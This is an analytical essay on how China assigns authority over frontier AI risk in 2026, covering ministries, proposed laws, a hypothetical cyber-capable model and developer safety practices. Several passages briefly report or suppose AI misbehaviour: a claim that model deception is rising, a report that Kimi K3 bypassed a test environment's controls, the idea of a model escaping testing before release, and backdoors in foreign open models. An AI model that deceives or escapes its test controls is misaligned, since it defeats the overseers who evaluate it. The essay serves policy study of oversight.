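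This method is better for describing a general pattern than for judging one country. Researchers who rely on public documents can see that an institution exists, but they can hardly tell how good its testers are or whether a ministry listens to them. CnAISDA, which does no testing, could still count in China's favour under this method.

At a symposium in March, Zeng Yi said the 2026 report would examine where views of AI risk agree and differ, and whether existing governance could adapt and coordinate (World Internet Conference, 2026). Experts from the OECD and UNESCO discussed the draft outline with staff of CAICT, Huawei, MiniMax and other Chinese organisations. The previous year's report had listed clear responsibilities among the aims of a global system (summarised in World Internet Conference, 2025), and the 2026 report applied this idea to national governments.

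This is a real change, but the report gives general advice to many countries and does not propose a plan for China. The conference would also be a surprising place to argue that CAC should share its powers, because CAC organises it and CNCERT was one of its founders.

The Wuzhen summit where the report appeared ended on 5 November. Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026) lists no new Chinese safety institution among the outcomes. The main new document was an initiative on open AI with 18 proposals, some of them on security and taking part in governance.

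### Signs that the need is still in dispute

Ministries have little reason to give up authority over a danger that a leading state think tank considers remote. In November 2025 the think tank, CAICT, gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term. CAICT is also the main testing body under MIIT, so its ranking probably influences the ministry.

Zhang Ya-Qin, the former president of Baidu, gave a more worried assessment a month later. According to AI Safety in China, he said in a lecture that the threat of people misusing AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had already risen from "low" to "medium", and that deception by models was becoming more prominent. CAICT's report had not discussed such weapons. Zhang and the report were closer on timing, since he expected truly autonomous general intelligence to take another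 15 to 20 years. An expert who accepts both of Zhang's estimates would want an authority to deal with misuse soon, but could leave loss of control for later.

Some people in industry still see the main problem as content safety, which the current system can handle. At Wuzhen, Fu Hongyu, who directs the AI governance centre at Alibaba's research institute, told Science and Technology Daily that content safety was a prominent difficulty, by which he meant whether AI-generated material is accurate and fits human values. CAC already checks for this before a chatbot reaches the public. If Fu is right about the priority, China needs better content tests but no new authority.

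Security officials are more alarmed about advanced models, particularly foreign ones. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Standard (2026). His ministry rarely comments publicly on frontier models. Chen wanted China to strengthen AI *anquan* in all areas. But an agency with power over Chinese releases could not stop an American model, so an official can share Chen's alarm and ask only for better defences.

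By November 2026 China still had no agency whose main job was to evaluate frontier risk, and no ministry had publicly announced plans for one. The government could have created one if it had made this a priority. In the previous two years it had launched CnAISDA, set up WG9 and persuaded 28 other countries to sign the agreement founding WAICO, though none of these took authority from a ministry. The leadership may doubt that China needs an evaluator with binding powers, or it may accept the need but be unable to settle which ministries should lose authority. The public record is consistent with both explanations, and different officials may well have different reasons.

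### Keeping the duties spread among ministries

Zeng Yi defends the present arrangement in *China's AI initiative focuses on openness, risk management* (2026), an article published during WAIC. He says one of China's institutional advantages is a "diversified, agile, and collaborative" model that links government, universities, research institutions, companies and social organisations. He also cites trial measures on ethics review that the government issued in April 2026, and guidelines that cover an AI model from research to use.

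Speaking in Wuzhen, Hu Naying, a deputy director for safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, described a similar approach. She said China combined graded supervision, risk control throughout a system's life and supporting standards to keep pace with the technology.

The case for this arrangement is that it allows speed and uses specialist knowledge. TC260 can revise a framework every year, which a legislature could not do with a law. The vulnerability specialists who warned about OpenClaw did not have to persuade a central AI agency first. Because there are several testers, no single official can quietly ignore them all. The arrangement also suits the ministries, since each keeps its own budget and contacts.

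Zeng and Hu both work for organisations that might lose influence if the state gave the job to somebody else. That does not make them wrong, but neither explains what happens when a tester finds a serious danger and no ministry considers it its responsibility. China's scattered bodies can evaluate models and define thresholds, two of the abilities Asia Society thinks a government needs. But nobody clearly has the authority to act on a dangerous capability unrelated to content.

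### Giving one existing body the lead

No Chinese ministry appears to have openly claimed the lead on frontier risk, and the idea of a lead ministry has clearer supporters abroad. Asia Society favours stronger testers among CnAISDA's members, while IAPS expected CAC to block a dangerous model.

CAC has the best legal position. *蓝皮书里的人工智能时代新变局* (Zhejiang Online, 2026) reports that by the end of August 2026 providers had completed filings for 1,112 generative AI services and registered 731 applications or functions. Authorities had also run campaigns against companies that failed to file or register, so developers already know the procedure and have reason to take it seriously. CAC could add a test for dangerous cyber skills to this procedure far sooner than the government could build a new agency.

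CAC's system handles many products with standard questions, but a proper study of one frontier model needs specialists who can spend weeks trying to make it attack a network. CAC would have to hire these specialists or rely on another body's. It might also treat frontier risk as a small addition to its work on political content, which it has done for much longer.

MIIT, by contrast, could draw testers from CAICT, but its main task is to help the industry grow, and it would have to tell a leading company to delay its best product. Alternatively, CAICT or the Shanghai AI Lab could test the models and CAC could make the decisions. That would combine technical skill with authority without a new agency, provided that CAC agreed in advance to act on the testers' results.

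The Ministry of Commerce became an unexpected candidate for authority over frontier models in 2026. RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Chinese officials met AI companies in July to discuss export restrictions or licences for frontier models, possibly including open ones. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that the ministry asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu AI about limiting foreigners' downloads of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Overseas customers could still have used the models as a service. By late October China had new AI export controls, which Concordia AI (2026) said would not end the release of open weights.

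Export licensing resembles the missing power because officials can block a model before it leaves the country. But the July discussions were about protecting Chinese technology. A licensing office with that aim would consider whether a foreign rival might benefit, and a model that endangered Chinese hospitals or banks could still reach Chinese users without an export licence. The US order to Anthropic in June was also an export control. In both countries, trade officials may find it easier to restrict a model than safety testers do.

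### Creating a new centre

Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University propose a permanent assessment centre for open models that would bring industry, safety experts and regulators into one organisation. They worry about the gaps in testing, and also that China has no adequate way to watch for hidden backdoors in foreign open models.

According to AI Safety in China, they sort models into three tiers by capability and spread:

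- limited risk, for models with low capability or restricted distribution
- medium risk, for models with both civilian and harmful uses whose distribution someone can still control
- high risk, for highly capable models that would be a serious threat if malicious people obtained them.

The best reason for such a centre is that nobody can recall an open model once it is published, so an assessment is most useful before then. The centre would also put regulators and testers together, so the people with authority would see the results early.

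The proposed centre would have authority only if a law required developers to submit their models and wait for an answer. Without such a law, the centre would be one more tester, even with regulators in it, and its work would overlap with that of CAICT and WG9. The companies taking part would help set the methods for judging their own products.

A very capable model could also fall into the lowest tier if its developer keeps it to itself, because its distribution would be restricted. This makes sense for a centre concerned with how models spread, but a model can do damage before release if it escapes from a test environment. Liao and Zhang think open models do not yet urgently need regulation, which gives the government little reason to hurry.

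### Assigning duties in a general AI law

Teams at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law have worked on model AI laws since 2023. Their earlier drafts would have created a new government agency for AI. In early 2026 both teams published articles that put more weight on extreme risks.

The Academy's team listed ten changes for a fourth version of its model law, including its demands for early warning and emergency response. The university's team, which wants similar measures, wrote that risks were shifting from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme".

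AI Safety in China notes that the university has invited guest experts who also helped write the Academy's model law. This overlap may bring the two proposals closer together, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence of a broad consensus among lawyers. Chinese state media shared the university's article widely, so the subject is evidently acceptable to discuss, though this does not amount to official support.

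Interest in legislation continued into the autumn. In October, Concordia AI again reported on expert draft AI laws. At a forum on internet law in Wuzhen on 4 November, Yu Jihong, president of Beijing Normal University, called for rules to fill gaps over who is responsible for autonomous agents' decisions, according to Guangming Online's *法治护航智能向善 全球共绘AI治理新图景* (2026). She proposed a grading system that regulators could adjust as the technology changes, while leaving room for innovation.

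Unlike frameworks and pledges, a law could require every developer to report dangerous results, name the authority that receives the reports, and punish companies that hide them. It could also settle disputes between ministries, because they would all have to follow the same text.

But the ministries would help write that text, and those with something to lose could resist until it named no particular agency. AI Safety in China considers it unclear whether or when China will pass a comprehensive law. Such a law might also change little, as happened when the legislature recently revised the Cybersecurity Law, adding an article on AI but no new duties for developers. The scholars' 2026 articles, as AI Safety in China summarises them, are much more specific about what developers should do than about who should enforce it. The mandatory standard for AI agents, which officials have begun drafting,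 may come first, but it may not cover the underlying models.

### A model with dangerous cyber skills

Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a model and its own testers find that it can break into well-defended networks. The laboratory had planned to offer the model to the Chinese public through an app and publish the weights. This scenario is plausible. RANE described Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws, although British testers found that its offensive cyber skills matched those of closed models from four months earlier.

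The table marks what would govern each step in November 2026. "Unknown" means that the public rules and accounts give no clear answer.

| Step | Status | What applies |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for cyber skills | Company choice | Developers' voluntary pledges promise tests before release but do not specify this one |
| Telling the authorities about the result | Unknown | TC260's emergency guide covers incidents in AI services, and a worrying test result may not count as one |
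| Getting an independent test | Company choice | The laboratory could ask CAICT, the Shanghai AI Lab or Concordia AI |
| Deciding whether the danger is too great | Guidance | TC260 has five risk levels; the Shanghai AI Lab advises suspending work beyond its red line |
| Filing the app before a public launch | Law | The provider needs CAC's clearance |
| Refusing clearance because of cyber skills | Unknown | CAC controls clearance, but the standard tests set no pass mark for this danger |
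| Publishing the weights | Unknown | The 2023 Measures deal with services to the public; export controls may affect foreign downloads |
| Using the model inside the laboratory | Company choice | The 2023 Measures do not cover research and development |
| Responding if the model attacks an outside system | Law and guidance; lead agency unknown | Cybersecurity incident rules, the police and CNCERT could all be involved |

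Reporting is probably the weakest step. Zhang Linghan has explained that officials rely on researchers to tell them about a serious danger. The laboratory would have to decide whether its result was serious enough to report and which agency to tell. It could reasonably choose CAC, MIIT or the Ministry of State Security, and each might assume that another was handling the matter.

Once senior officials knew, they could probably stop the app. Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months in 2023 while CAC finished its rules, according to The Standard, and released many of them once the rules took effect. A developer that depends on CAC for its next product would be unlikely to defy a request to wait, even if the legal basis were weak. Stopping the release of the weights would be harder, because the laboratory could publish them in minutes. Officials would have to act before publication,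 which again depends on somebody telling them.

The present rules also discourage laboratories from testing their models for cyber skills. A laboratory that tests carefully and reports what it finds may face a delay, while a competitor that never tests for these skills can release its model on time. Voluntary reporting would not solve this problem. Compulsory testing of every model above a certain capability would reduce it, because careful laboratories would no longer be the only ones at risk of a delay.

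With independent testing, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Lab might disagree, as they seemed to over cyber risks in 2025. An official with several days to decide would need to know beforehand which test counts. Choosing a test and naming the office that receives the result would take less political effort than founding an agency, and would close much of the gap in this case. The office would still need legal power to order a delay if a company refused to cooperate.

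This arrangement would not cover internal use unless the duty began with training instead of release. A regulator that relies on filings learns about a model when the company is ready to sell it, and the company's staff may have been using it for months by then. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, and The Standard contrasts this with Anthropic's position.

### What developers do in the meantime

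Developers have published little about their own safety tests. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found published tests for only 31 of 857 model releases, or less than 4%. This is good evidence that outsiders cannot check most releases, but developers may have tested more models without publishing the results. The count also gives a minor update the same weight as a flagship model, and a published test may cover only harmful content.

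The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rates Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers and credits it with building some safety research into its products. The index also recommends that Meta make its risk thresholds measurable and set up audits of its safety framework, so weak external checking is a problem beyond China too.

Several Chinese companies changed their practices in the autumn of 2026, according to Concordia AI. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Widening access step by step gives a developer time to notice misuse and fix weaknesses before everyone has the model. A staged release loses much of its value once the weights are public, so the timing of their publication matters most.

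Moonshot AI took steps to prevent its Kimi models from being used for cyberattacks about two months after British researchers reported that Kimi K3 had bypassed a test environment's controls. Restrictions on a company's own service can make it harder for customers to carry out attacks, but they offer less protection when people run downloaded copies of the models.

ByteDance set up a new safety department. Such a department can run tests that a product team would skip, and it gives regulators a contact at the company. Its influence depends on whether it can delay a launch over the objections of the product's managers, who ultimately answer to the same company as the safety staff. If the government later requires developers to test and report, companies with safety departments will find it easier to comply than those that have to hire their first safety staff.
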